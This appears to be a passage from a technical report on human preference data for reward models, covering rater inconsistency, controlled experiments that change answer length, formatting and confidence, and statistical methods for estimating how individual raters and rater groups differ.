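Even a perfect record of someone's tastes could not predict every rating, because people's judgements are not always consistent. After the conversations in PRISM-X, participants both ranked the four models and rated them on a slider. The ranking implied by the ratings had the same favourite as the direct ranking in only 68.8% of trials. The average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which means they agreed on the order of about 79% of pairs (ignoring ties). Participants made both judgements about the same conversations in one sitting, so their tastes are unlikely to have changed in between. The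 inconsistency probably arose partly because the differences between models were small and the two judgements used different answer formats.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 pairs of ratings in the original PRISM data where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The true rate may be higher, because the same paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. For both figures to be right, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by around 60 points or more on average.

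In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person wrote "Hello" on three occasions, received the same short greeting each time and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the rater had no real preference to report in 25 of the 44 cases and formed one on the spot in another 14. They selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the cases show how large the differences can be but not how common they are.

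The competing answers could also explain some of these cases. In an opening turn, a rater scored an answer alongside those of up to three other models, and these other models changed between conversations. A plain greeting may deserve a higher score next to three broken answers than next to three friendlier ones.

Such inconsistency does not necessarily distort a rater's length weight. If someone in a generous mood scores every answer in a conversation 20 points higher, the conversation constant absorbs the change. Only changes in how the rater scores one answer relative to the others affect the estimated weight. If these changes are unrelated to length, they make the estimate noisier, so an analyst needs more scores from the rater to tell whether they favour long answers.

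## Experiments that change only length, layout or confidence

The length weights from PRISM do not show whether raters like extra words or the information those words carry. To separate the two, researchers have to change one feature of a response, keep everything else the same and ask people to judge it. Most such experiments report only the average preference across raters, although the published figures sometimes contain hints that raters differ.

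### Comparing versions of the same answer

Like the specialist who valued completeness, a rater can appear to favour length in ordinary labels because longer answers contain more useful detail. If that rater and a typical one instead compare an answer with a padded version of it, both versions contain the same detail, so the apparent interaction disappears unless the rater really does like padding.

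In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), the two kinds of evidence gave opposite results. Among 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models, when only one response contained jargon, the label favoured that response 54.4% of the time. But when people compared two versions of the same answer, one with jargon and one in plain language, they preferred the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Differences in prompts and raters may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary responses.

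Rewriting is the difficult step in these experiments because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct a mistake or change the tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used a procedure called RATE that rewrites each answer twice. To test length, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the longer version again. Raters compared the two rewrites and never saw the original, so any changes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites text would affect both.

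The procedure does not guarantee that only one feature changes. In one example, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version is wordier, but it also mentions jogging and recommends at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful.

### Padded answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited raters on Prolific and collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs of shorter and longer answers. Raters could choose either answer or call it a tie, and had to explain their choice. The majority preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of cases, which is consistent with 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority. On average, four reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of cases.

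People in this experiment therefore tended to dislike extra length, while PRISM raters tended to reward it. The PRISM answers were typically under 60 words, so a longer one could easily contain something the reader needed. GPT-4o's answers had no such limit, and the instruction was only to lengthen them.

The raters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. For length, this rate was 71.9%, which implies that all three raters agreed on only about 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people choosing by coin toss would all agree a quarter of the time, or on about 22 pairs.

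Such disagreement could mean that some people like longer answers and others dislike them, or that most people barely care and choose almost at random. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because each participant judged at most three pairs, and the 300 participants made only 300 judgements in total. That is too few to estimate individual preferences, and Bharadwaj and colleagues do not estimate them.

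### Reversing which legal answer is longer

*JudgmentBench* made the weaker answer the longer one. Claude Opus 4.6 had written answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"). The instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and analytical depth, to the chosen level. The researchers then kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, the new version would have about 1,300.

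Twelve of the original 51 lawyers returned and made 300 judgements, each on a pair that the same lawyer had already judged at the original lengths.

| Comparison | Judgements | Chose the excellent answer when it was longer | Chose the excellent answer when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

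When the excellent answer became the shorter one, the lawyers no longer preferred it. To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, *JudgmentBench* uses two equations, here in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

The original advantage over an even chance was 20.3 points. L, the part associated with length, is half the difference between 70.3 and 43.7, or 13.3 points. Q, the part associated with everything else, is the remaining 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the advantage, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

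The equations assume that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that Q stays the same after the reversal. The second assumption could easily fail. If the extra words contained useful legal analysis that cut Q, the excellent answer's other advantages, by 5 points, L would be 10.8 points and its share about 53%. If they instead made the weaker answer tedious and raised Q by 5 points, L's share would be about 78%.

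*JudgmentBench* warns against calling the 66% a length bias, because good legal work often covers exceptions and details that take space. For the reversal, it reports no control group in which lawyers judged unchanged pairs a second time, so part of the drop could come from a general change in their judgements between sessions.

Which answer was longer seemed to matter more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better answer, which was nearly always the longer one, 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (under about 340 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (over 960 words). *JudgmentBench* found no significant trend. If raters mainly notice which answer is longer, a weight per 100 words will fit their choices badly, so analysts should also try a model that records only which answer is longer.

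### Did the lawyers differ?

*JudgmentBench* reports that individual lawyers differed substantially in how much better they recovered the intended order of quality when comparing answers than when scoring them against a list of criteria. These are not differences in preference for length. Overall, the lawyers chose the better answer 66.9% of the time. Leaving out any one lawyer kept this rate between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no single lawyer was responsible for the average, though the lawyers may still have disagreed with each other.

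Experience may have affected the lawyers' choices. Those with four to seven years in practice chose the better answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. Because the better answer was almost always longer, the most experienced lawyers also chose the longer answer less often. They may have cared less about length, or they may have disagreed with the definition of quality built into the instructions. Only seven lawyers were in that group, so a few unusual people could also have produced the difference.

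The reversal offers a better test, because a lawyer who follows length should change their choices when the lengths change. *JudgmentBench* does not report the effect for each lawyer, but its confidence interval suggests that the effect varied. The reversal reduced choices of the excellent answer by an average of 26.7 percentage points. If all 300 judgements had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 15 points wide. The reported interval, from 11.3 to 41.1, is twice as wide because the researchers calculated it by resampling lawyers, each with all their judgements.

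If the lawyers had judged equal numbers of pairs, the extra width of the published interval would imply that the drop had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points across lawyers. Some would have changed their choices often and others hardly at all. This estimate is rough. Uneven workloads would make the implied spread smaller, and the lawyers may also have differed because they judged different tasks.

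The released data would allow a direct test of whether the drop varies between lawyers, but probably not reliable estimates for individuals. The lawyers averaged 25 judgements each, which gives an individual drop a standard error of about 13 points. A random-slope model could test for variation using the data from all 12 lawyers, but with so few people its estimate of the amount of variation would be imprecise.

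Language models judging the original pairs also differed. GPT-5.4 chose the better answer 59.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 89.0% of the time. They did not judge the reversed pairs, so Claude Opus 4.8 may have recognised quality more reliably or followed length more closely.

### Clinicians who preferred longer answers

Without an experiment that changes length, it is much harder to tell why raters prefer longer responses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers to medical questions without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. They also scored the answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for clinically meaningful problems.

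The preferred answers were systematically longer, but clinicians gave negative harmlessness scores to 49.7% of longer answers and 22.6% of shorter ones. Difficult cases may explain part of this difference, because they can require longer answers and lead to more mistakes. Answers to longer case descriptions also had more failures, and the models did not all answer the same questions.

In the 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness scores for both answers, the preferred answer scored no higher than the other 46.0% of the time. The two tied in 42% of comparisons, and the preferred answer scored lower in 4.0%. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time. The study found that many preferences carried no information about safety, although its title, *Preferred, Not Safer*, could easily be read to mean that clinicians usually preferred the more dangerous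 answer.

Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different properties predicted the choices. Length, clarity and completeness together had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.588, slightly above the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. This comparison doesn't show how much the clinicians valued word count, because the first group also includes their own ratings of clarity and completeness. Elhassan and colleagues call all three "surface" features, but completeness is part of the substance of a medical answer.

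The paper uses these analyses to explore possible mechanisms, not to estimate causal effects. A causal test would compare answers that give the same medical advice at different lengths. The published length results combine all clinicians, although the data contain an average of about 36 comparisons per clinician. A random-slope model could test whether clinicians vary in how much they favour longer answers, if it accounted for differences between specialties in the cases and in how long the answers to those cases need to be.

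### Lists, bold text and vague answers

People seem to value formatting even when the content stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewriting procedure to compare structured answers, such as numbered lists, with unstructured ones. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of cases, and people preferred it about equally often. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature in the study.

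Raters also agreed more about structure than about length. The agreement rate of 80.7% implies that about 40 of the 95 pairs with a clear majority had unanimous votes. Because the average preference for lists was strong, fewer raters could have had the opposite preference, but some may still have favoured lists more strongly than others. As in the length experiment, each person made too few judgements to measure such differences.

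The paper's appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure in the layout experiment as it does for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error. If the experiment did use that prompt, some of the supposedly unstructured answers may have kept their lists, and the measured preference would partly reflect other differences between the versions.

To test for vagueness, the experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite answers in two versions of roughly the same length, one that mentioned many points without explaining any and one that explained a single point in more depth. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. However, they knew what the experiment was testing, and three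 people are too few to show much about how other raters differ.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may notice a feature more readily when it is the main difference between two responses. Someone who rejects obvious padding in such a pair might overlook it when the responses also differ in facts, tone and organisation. An experiment can therefore measure a feature's weight accurately for its own pairs but overstate it for ordinary labelling.

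Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested formatting with a simpler change. They collected responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text or emojis, and paired each with a copy that had the pattern removed. Seven language models judged 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how often four of these models preferred the version with the pattern, counting each tie as half.

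| Model used as rater | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |

These are clear rater-by-feature interactions, with language models as the raters. Skywork-Critic almost always preferred emojis and FsfairX usually rejected them, yet both strongly favoured bold text. With 200 pairs, sampling error is at most about 7 percentage points in either direction, far too small to explain the difference over emojis.

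People did not judge the edited pairs, so the human evidence comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the responses people preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected. When GPT-4 judged responses in a different dataset, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically prefers such formatting more strongly than people do. They may be right, but the two datasets contain different responses, and the preferred responses were also longer in both. Having people judge the 200 edited pairs for each pattern would give a fairer comparison.

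Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small number of labels can create a formatting bias. They removed responses that used the format being tested, which left about 71,600 preference labels, then added labels that always favoured that format. Adding 0.7%, or about 500 labels, in favour of lists raised the trained reward model's preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. Adding the same share in favour of bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

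One busy rater could easily supply 500 labels. The experiment exaggerates the effect such a rater would normally have, because every added label favoured the pattern and no other labels involved it. In an ordinary dataset, other raters' choices would partly offset the bias. But a strong preference in a small part of the pool can matter if few other labels involve the same feature.

### Confident answers and missed errors

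Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on confidence in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They gave five language models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, hidden instructions to sound assertive or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, producing 1,500 responses.

One group of crowdworkers scored the responses' overall quality from 1 to 5, a separate group marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and complex the responses were. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers missed.

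Responses written under the assertive instruction received slightly higher quality scores than those written without a style instruction, and those written under the uncertain instruction scored lowest. Across responses, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, which is weaker evidence of bias than the effect of the instructions because good answers may also sound more assertive.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors more often in assertive responses and less often in uncertain ones. They reported more factual errors in responses written under the uncertain instruction than in ordinary responses, whereas the researchers' own checks found fewer. Confident wording can therefore make raters less likely to notice that an answer is wrong, as well as influence which answers they like.

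The instructions changed more than confidence. Responses that sounded simpler were also likely to sound less assertive. Uncertain responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, although Hosking and colleagues excluded them from their main error results. The lower quality scores for uncertain responses may therefore partly reflect missing content.

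Hosking and colleagues report averages, not separate effects for each rater. Because one group scored quality and another looked for errors, the study cannot show whether the raters who most liked confident answers were also the most likely to miss mistakes.

### Newer evidence on expressed uncertainty

Later studies confirm that wording affects how people see an answer, but most do not measure which answer people prefer. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), people saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations of different lengths and phrases ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The phrases strongly influenced people's confidence in the answers. Because the phrases were linked to the model's internal confidence, trusting the more confident answers could have been sensible.

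*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedged messages in a task where people decided whether to accept an AI's moves. Compared with a condition in which the board was visible, people perceived 24.9 points less confidence in the hedged messages, but the quality of their decisions did not differ significantly. In a "self-hedged" condition, perceived confidence was about as low, but people accepted wrong moves 13.8 percentage points more often than with the other hedged messages. Hedges that sound equally uncertain can thus differ in how useful they are, so a rater who rewards one hedged answer and rejects another may be responding to the quality of the warning.

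*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference labels in datasets used to train language models and found that people were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty. The study used existing labels and did not vary confidence alone, so the uncertain responses may also have been less informative.

Language models used as raters can prefer confident answers even when nothing else differs. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), a model judged answers in several languages. When it judged answers one at a time, it was 99.8% accurate and treated assertive and hedged answers almost equally. When it had to choose between two equally correct answers, it picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. Even a slight preference can decide nearly every choice if the judge is consistent and the answers are otherwise equal, so this result does not show that the model would choose a much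 less accurate answer because it was assertive. Measuring the strength of the preference would require pairs in which the confident answer was worse.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much raters differ in the weight they give to confidence when labelling AI responses. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 science-news experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke, which *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises. Disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect on readers, but those who scored high on a scale of preference for hearing about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it. Low scorers found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt. However, trust in a news story may not predict choices between chatbot answers.

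Reanalysing some AI experiments could not provide the missing estimate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. Its exploratory analysis gave each participant a random intercept, which allows for people who generally report high or low confidence. But each participant saw only one type of display, so researchers cannot compare the same person's reactions to different displays.

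### A reanalysis that could measure the differences

Hosking and colleagues released their data, which could provide a first estimate if the files identify the raters and enough of them scored both assertive and uncertain responses. For rater j, an analyst could model each quality score as

score = a + m + (w + d(j)) × x − C(j) + error

Here a is a constant for the prompt and m is a constant for the language model that wrote the response. The value of x is 1 for the assertive instruction, 0 for no style instruction and −1 for the uncertain one. The other terms mean the same as before, except that w and d(j) now apply to assertiveness instead of length.

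Basing x on the instruction is safer than basing it on the crowdworkers' assertiveness scores, which may be higher for good answers. The analyst should leave out refusals and check whether the result changes after controlling for length. The likelihood-ratio test would compare this model with one in which every d(j) is zero. Because severity already varies between raters and may correlate with how much they favour assertiveness, the test's 5% threshold in a large sample would be 5.14, not 2.71.

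With the error labels, the analyst could also test whether confident wording misleads some crowdworkers more than others. Among responses that Hosking and colleagues judged to contain a factual error, the analyst could model whether each crowdworker noticed it and let the effect of assertiveness vary between crowdworkers. However, the 300 checked examples may contain too few errors for a precise answer.

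A new experiment could avoid the changes in length and content. Each pair would contain the same answer twice, once with confident wording and once with hedged wording of about the same length, in random order. Half the answers would be correct and half wrong, so that confidence did not predict accuracy. Raters would choose between the versions, and the analyst would estimate a random slope for confidence. Further pairs, in which only the confident answer contained a mistake, would show how much accuracy each rater gave up for confidence.

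If raters chose the confident version 80% of the time, each choice would provide 0.16 units of information, compared with about 0.25 when choices are nearly even. With 100 raters, detecting the same spread between raters as in the earlier example would then take about 62 pairs per rater instead of 40.

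## Rater groups and individual weights: the Community Alignment dataset and related studies

Experiments that suggest raters differ rarely show which raters differ. Preferences could vary between groups that developers can identify beforehand, such as raters with less education, between groups that can only be identified from the raters' choices, or from one individual to another. If the weight raters give to length depends on education, developers can recruit a pool with the right mix of education levels, but balancing the pool won't remove individual differences.

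Demographics did not help predict choices in PRISM, but that dataset has few labels per person. Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta, has more labels per person.

### Who rated and what they compared

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The pool had 3,196 people, according to Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. Zhang and colleagues hired them through a labelling platform, balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity, and told raters to give their own opinion. The median rater made 67 comparisons. (The same paper reports a survey of 15,000 people by the polling company YouGov, but those people did not produce the labels.)

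Raters usually wrote their own prompts. Llama 3.3 70B generated four responses to each prompt, and the rater picked the best. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

The four responses came from a single request for answers that represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because answers generated separately by a language model tend to resemble one another. On a set of everyday prompts, 15% of the sets of four generated separately contained an answer that reflected traditional values, compared with 60% of the sets generated together. For answers that stressed economic and physical security, the shares were 30% and 53%. A religious rater's choice cannot reveal their values if no response in the set appeals to those values.

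The same is true of length. When a rater chooses among four roughly equally attractive responses, the choice gives information about their length weight equal to the variance of the four lengths. If lengths within a set have a standard deviation of 50 words, 67 choices give a rater's weight a standard error of about 0.24 logits per 100 words. But asking for diverse values does not guarantee diverse lengths, and with a standard deviation of 20 words the standard error is about 0.61, so only an extreme preference for longer or shorter responses would be detectable.

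Analysts often split a choice among four responses into three pairs, each with the chosen response and one rejected response. The three pairs come from one decision, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent makes the standard error of a feature weight about 30% too small if the four responses are about equally attractive. An analyst can avoid this by modelling the choice among all four or by resampling whole raters.

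In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged the same responses in 2,582 cases, so analysts can compare raters without having to estimate the quality of the responses. These cases contain at least 25,820 judgements, or about eight per rater if every rater took part, which is too few to identify an individual rater's preferences.

### Labels that reward models have to memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues studied which preference labels a reward model can predict from general patterns and which it has to memorise. They used PRISM and an English-language subset of Community Alignment, with about 770 raters from India and the United States and 137,000 response pairs.

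They trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. Each subset left out a fifth of the raters, so every pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five. For each pair, they calculated

memorisation = T − H

where T is the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to the chosen response, and H is the same average for models that had not seen it. If T is 0.90 and H is 0.60, memorisation is 0.30. The models made three passes through the data, although their accuracy on new pairs peaked after one, which gave them more opportunity to memorise.

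Verhoeven and colleagues then trained another network to predict T, H and memorisation from response features and rater characteristics. To see which inputs mattered, they used SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from individual inputs. The table shows how membership of each education group shifted those contributions in Community Alignment. The numbers are useful for comparing groups, but they are not changes in probability.

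| Rater's education | Share of pairs | Effect on T | Effect on H | Effect on memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most completed secondary school | 22% | −0.59 | −0.82 | +0.34 |
| Some post-secondary | 7% | −0.22 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Post-secondary graduate | 37% | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Some or complete graduate degree | 33% | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.08 |

The choices of the least educated group were much harder to predict, especially for models that had not been trained on them. The reward models received no information about education, so any effect had to come through the prompts and choices. This group made up about 14% of the raters but supplied 22% of the pairs, so its members had more influence on the reward model than if each rater had supplied the same number of pairs.

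High memorisation can come from random choices as well as from unusual preferences. Suppose a group chooses by tossing a coin. A model that has not seen the labels will give the chosen response an average probability of 50%, because its correct and incorrect predictions cancel out. If memorising the labels raises this to 80%, memorisation is 0.30, although the group has no preferences. A group that consistently dislikes long answers could produce the same value if the rest of the pool likes them.

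The group's average H could help distinguish these explanations. On pairs that differ mainly in length, choosing at random gives an H of about 50%, while a consistent dislike of length lowers it. A direct test would add an education-by-length interaction to a model of the choices. Verhoeven and colleagues do not report this interaction.

Their results for length suggest that a reward model might reproduce the recorded choices of a minority of raters who prefer short answers and still favour longer answers to new prompts. In PRISM, the reward models readily predicted choices of longer or more complex responses but had to memorise many of the exceptions, and raters who prefer short answers would supply a large share of those. The pattern for length was much weaker in Community Alignment, where the same language model wrote every response.

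### Education or recruitment?

Verhoeven and colleagues tried to explain why the less educated group stood out. They found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics. The largest difference was in recruitment. Zhang and colleagues had recruited raters in two waves, and the second was meant to raise the share of less educated people.

As a result, education and recruitment wave almost coincide. About 13% of all raters joined in the second wave with at most a secondary education, while only 2% joined in the first wave with that education. Another 1% joined in the second wave with some post-secondary education, but no second-wave rater had graduated from a post-secondary course.

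Anything that changed between the waves could therefore look like an effect of education. The platform may have recruited different people, explained the task differently or offered different pay. Verhoeven and colleagues first write that the reward models memorised a trait of these users, but later list the recruitment wave among the dataset's artefacts. The second interpretation is more cautious, though the data do not rule out a real effect of education.

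A logistic-regression DIF test would have the same problem. It could show that less educated raters reward length differently even when responses are perfectly matched on quality, because matching does not control for the conditions in which people rated them.

An analyst could add a wave-by-length term alongside the education-by-length term. But the rounded shares imply a correlation of about 0.88 between low education and being in the second wave, so separating the two effects would take four to five times as many raters as estimating one alone. The evidence would come mainly from about 15 less educated people in the first wave and about eight better educated people in the second. If length weights vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, comparing those 15 people with the rest of the first wave gives a standard error of at least 0.10. Even with unlimited labels from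 each person, the difference would have to be at least about 0.3 logits for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Developers can prevent the problem by recruiting people from every group in every wave. If they discover late that a group has too few people, they can include some people from the other groups in the new wave. This is cheaper than repeating the whole collection and lets analysts compare the groups under the same conditions.

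### Rater characteristics and text features in one model

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, estimated interactions between rater groups and features directly. Their raters judged how hateful, toxic or offensive online comments were, so the results are not about preferences between AI responses, but the method would work for those preferences with few changes.

They model each rating as

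rating = features + characteristics + (characteristic × characteristic) + (feature × characteristic) + rater constant + comment constant + error

The features include word counts, readability and hedges such as "probably". The rater characteristics include age, gender, education and political views. The rater constant accounts for how severely each rater scores overall, and the comment constant accounts for whatever makes a comment more offensive to everyone. The feature-by-characteristic terms are the group interactions.

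Each model had hundreds of effects, so some would look large by chance. Maurer and colleagues therefore used a horseshoe prior, a statistical assumption that pulls small or uncertain estimates close to zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged. They counted an effect as "surviving" if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Effects in the model | Surviving interactions between rater characteristics and text features |
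|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 455 | Age with hateful words; gender with names of people |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 677 | Ideology with words of surprise; education with hedges; Hindu religion with non-standard words |
| D3CODE, in two halves | 816 | Several, including Egyptian raters with text length |
| CTDP, in three subsets | 1,652 | None that survived in more than one subset |

In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness ratings more than younger raters'. No separate effect of age remained, so an analyst who compared only the age groups' average ratings would have missed this difference.

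The interactions with hedges and text length are the closest to confidence and length in AI responses. The education effect followed a curve, so it does not show that tolerance for hedges rises steadily with education. Hedges also serve different purposes in the two kinds of text, since they may soften an insult in a hostile comment but warn the reader of a possible mistake in an answer to a question.

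Maurer and colleagues plot the sizes of the interactions but give no table of estimates. They also warn against comparing effect sizes in D3CODE, because they put the text features on a common scale but not the raters' scores for moral values. The study therefore gives better evidence about which interactions exist than about which are large enough to matter.

Even whether these effects appear depends on which raters are sampled. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE raters into two halves with similar characteristics and fitted the same model to each. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. Some of the others may be real effects that fell just short of the threshold in one half, but a developer with only one half of the data could not tell.

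The interaction with Hindu religion probably arose by chance from which raters were assigned which comments. Comments with many misspellings, slang terms or non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful. As with the second recruitment wave, the group label reflected how the data were collected, in this case how comments were assigned to raters, which developers can randomise.

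The rater constants also had a large effect on the results. Maurer and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of POPQUORN that had allowed for differences between comments but not between raters. In that analysis, 14 of the 16 demographic effects were significant, but none remained significant when they added a constant for each rater. For raters aged 25 to 29, the estimated difference in offensiveness barely changed, from −0.300 to −0.297 points, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.159.

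The first analysis treated each person's ratings as independent. Adding a constant for each rater corrects this for severity, but the group interactions would also need random slopes. Maurer and colleagues left these out, so their intervals for group interactions may be too narrow. They did so partly because the models would have taken too much computing power. The models they did fit ran for almost 58 days in total.

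### Groups not known in advance

People who share a taste may have no demographic characteristic in common. Analysts can use mixture facets models to look for such groups in the ratings. Jin and Wang (2017), in *Assessment of Differential Rater Functioning in Latent Classes with New Mixture Facets Models*, extended the many-facet Rasch model to cases where a rater treats unrecorded groups of examinees differently. The same idea can be applied to preference labels to look for unrecorded groups of raters.

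Suppose every rater belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and class g has its own length weight, w(g). The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

log-odds = [q(A) − q(B)] + w(g) × [x(A) − x(B)] + p

The program estimates the weight and size of each class, and the probability that each rater belongs to it. One common method starts with a guess, then alternates between calculating how well each class explains each rater's choices and re-estimating the class weights. When it re-estimates a class's weight, it counts each rater in proportion to their probability of belonging to that class.

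In the mixed pool from the start of the report, half the raters have a length weight of 0.6 logits per 100 words and half ignore length. When two equally good responses differ by 100 words, raters in the first group pick the longer one 65% of the time, and raters in the second group pick it 50% of the time. A rater who picks the longer response in 26 of 40 such pairs has an 86% probability of belonging to the first group. For a rater who picks it in 23 of 40, the probability is about 51%.

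Assigning each rater to the more probable class would misclassify about 18% of raters with 40 pairs each, and about 2% with 200 pairs each. These calculations assume that the analyst already knows the weights and sizes of the classes. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from the same data, so the error rates would be higher.

The number of classes is also unknown, so analysts usually fit models with one, two, three or more classes and choose the one that best balances fit and simplicity. A better fit with two classes does not prove that two types of people exist. Even if length weights vary smoothly from person to person, a model with two or three classes may approximate the spread well enough to be chosen.

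The mixed pool has an average weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A random-slope model can reproduce both numbers with a single normal distribution that has no groups. Distinguishing that distribution from a mixture of groups requires estimates for individual raters that are precise enough to show whether many or very few of them lie near the average. A mixture model is most useful when the classes are far apart or differ in several features, such as when one class likes long answers with lists and another likes short paragraphs.

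Careless raters can also form a class, so the analyst should check a class's weight on quality before describing its members as people who do not care about length. The analyst should also check whether class membership varies with recruitment wave, prompt type and date. A hidden class of mostly second-wave raters would have the same two possible explanations as the education group.

### Features found by a program and weights for each rater

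*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to find features in preference data, whereas the studies above start with features that researchers chose.

The program first turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content and style, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from a short list of features, only a few of which are active for any pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two responses differ. A regression on the recorded choices shows which features raters favour.

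*What's In My Human Feedback?* applied the method to seven datasets and found that a few readable features accounted for most of the preference signal the method could detect. An apparently earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports five to ten important features per dataset and gives the example of a response with several paragraphs and headers. The method can therefore identify formatting as a feature without anyone choosing to test for it.

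Movva and colleagues also estimated separate weights for each rater in Community Alignment, using features they class as subjective. They report that these weights improved the prediction of preferences, but do not give the size of the improvement in their abstract. Chen and colleagues, however, found that personal weights did not improve the predicted order of answers in PRISM. Community Alignment has more labels per rater and more varied responses, and either could explain the difference.

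The improvement is evidence that raters differ, but it does not show that they differ in how much they reward length. Subjective features can concern the content of a response, such as whether travel advice stresses luxury or sustainability, and raters may disagree about content much more than about length. An analyst could measure the contribution of style by giving raters individual weights only on length, formatting and confidence, then checking how much of the improvement remains.

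Personal weights also require reproducible features. Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues had reported, and several of the features they found were almost identical to each other. In Community Alignment, they obtained one feature described as a narrative format without bullet lists and another described as narrative paragraphs instead of a list. A rater's dislike of lists could appear as a weight on either feature or be divided between them. Verhoeven and colleagues used different embeddings and added a second training goal, so their difficulty does not show that the original features were wrong. Still, a program can count list lines directly, which is safer than relying on these features to measure list use.

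### Should reward models keep the differences?

Some differences between raters reflect legitimate taste. Zhang and colleagues imagine two people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One wants an answer that affirms their faith, and the other wants a secular one. Neither is mistaken, and correcting their labels to agree would erase the preferences the labels were meant to record.

A similar argument applies to style, because people need different amounts of detail. *EvalueSteer* (Ghate and colleagues, 2025) treats style preferences as instructions that a reward model should follow. It is a benchmark of about 166,000 synthetic response pairs that vary in the values they express and in four aspects of style: verbosity, readability, confidence and warmth. In each test, a model receives a description of a user and has to choose the response that user would prefer.

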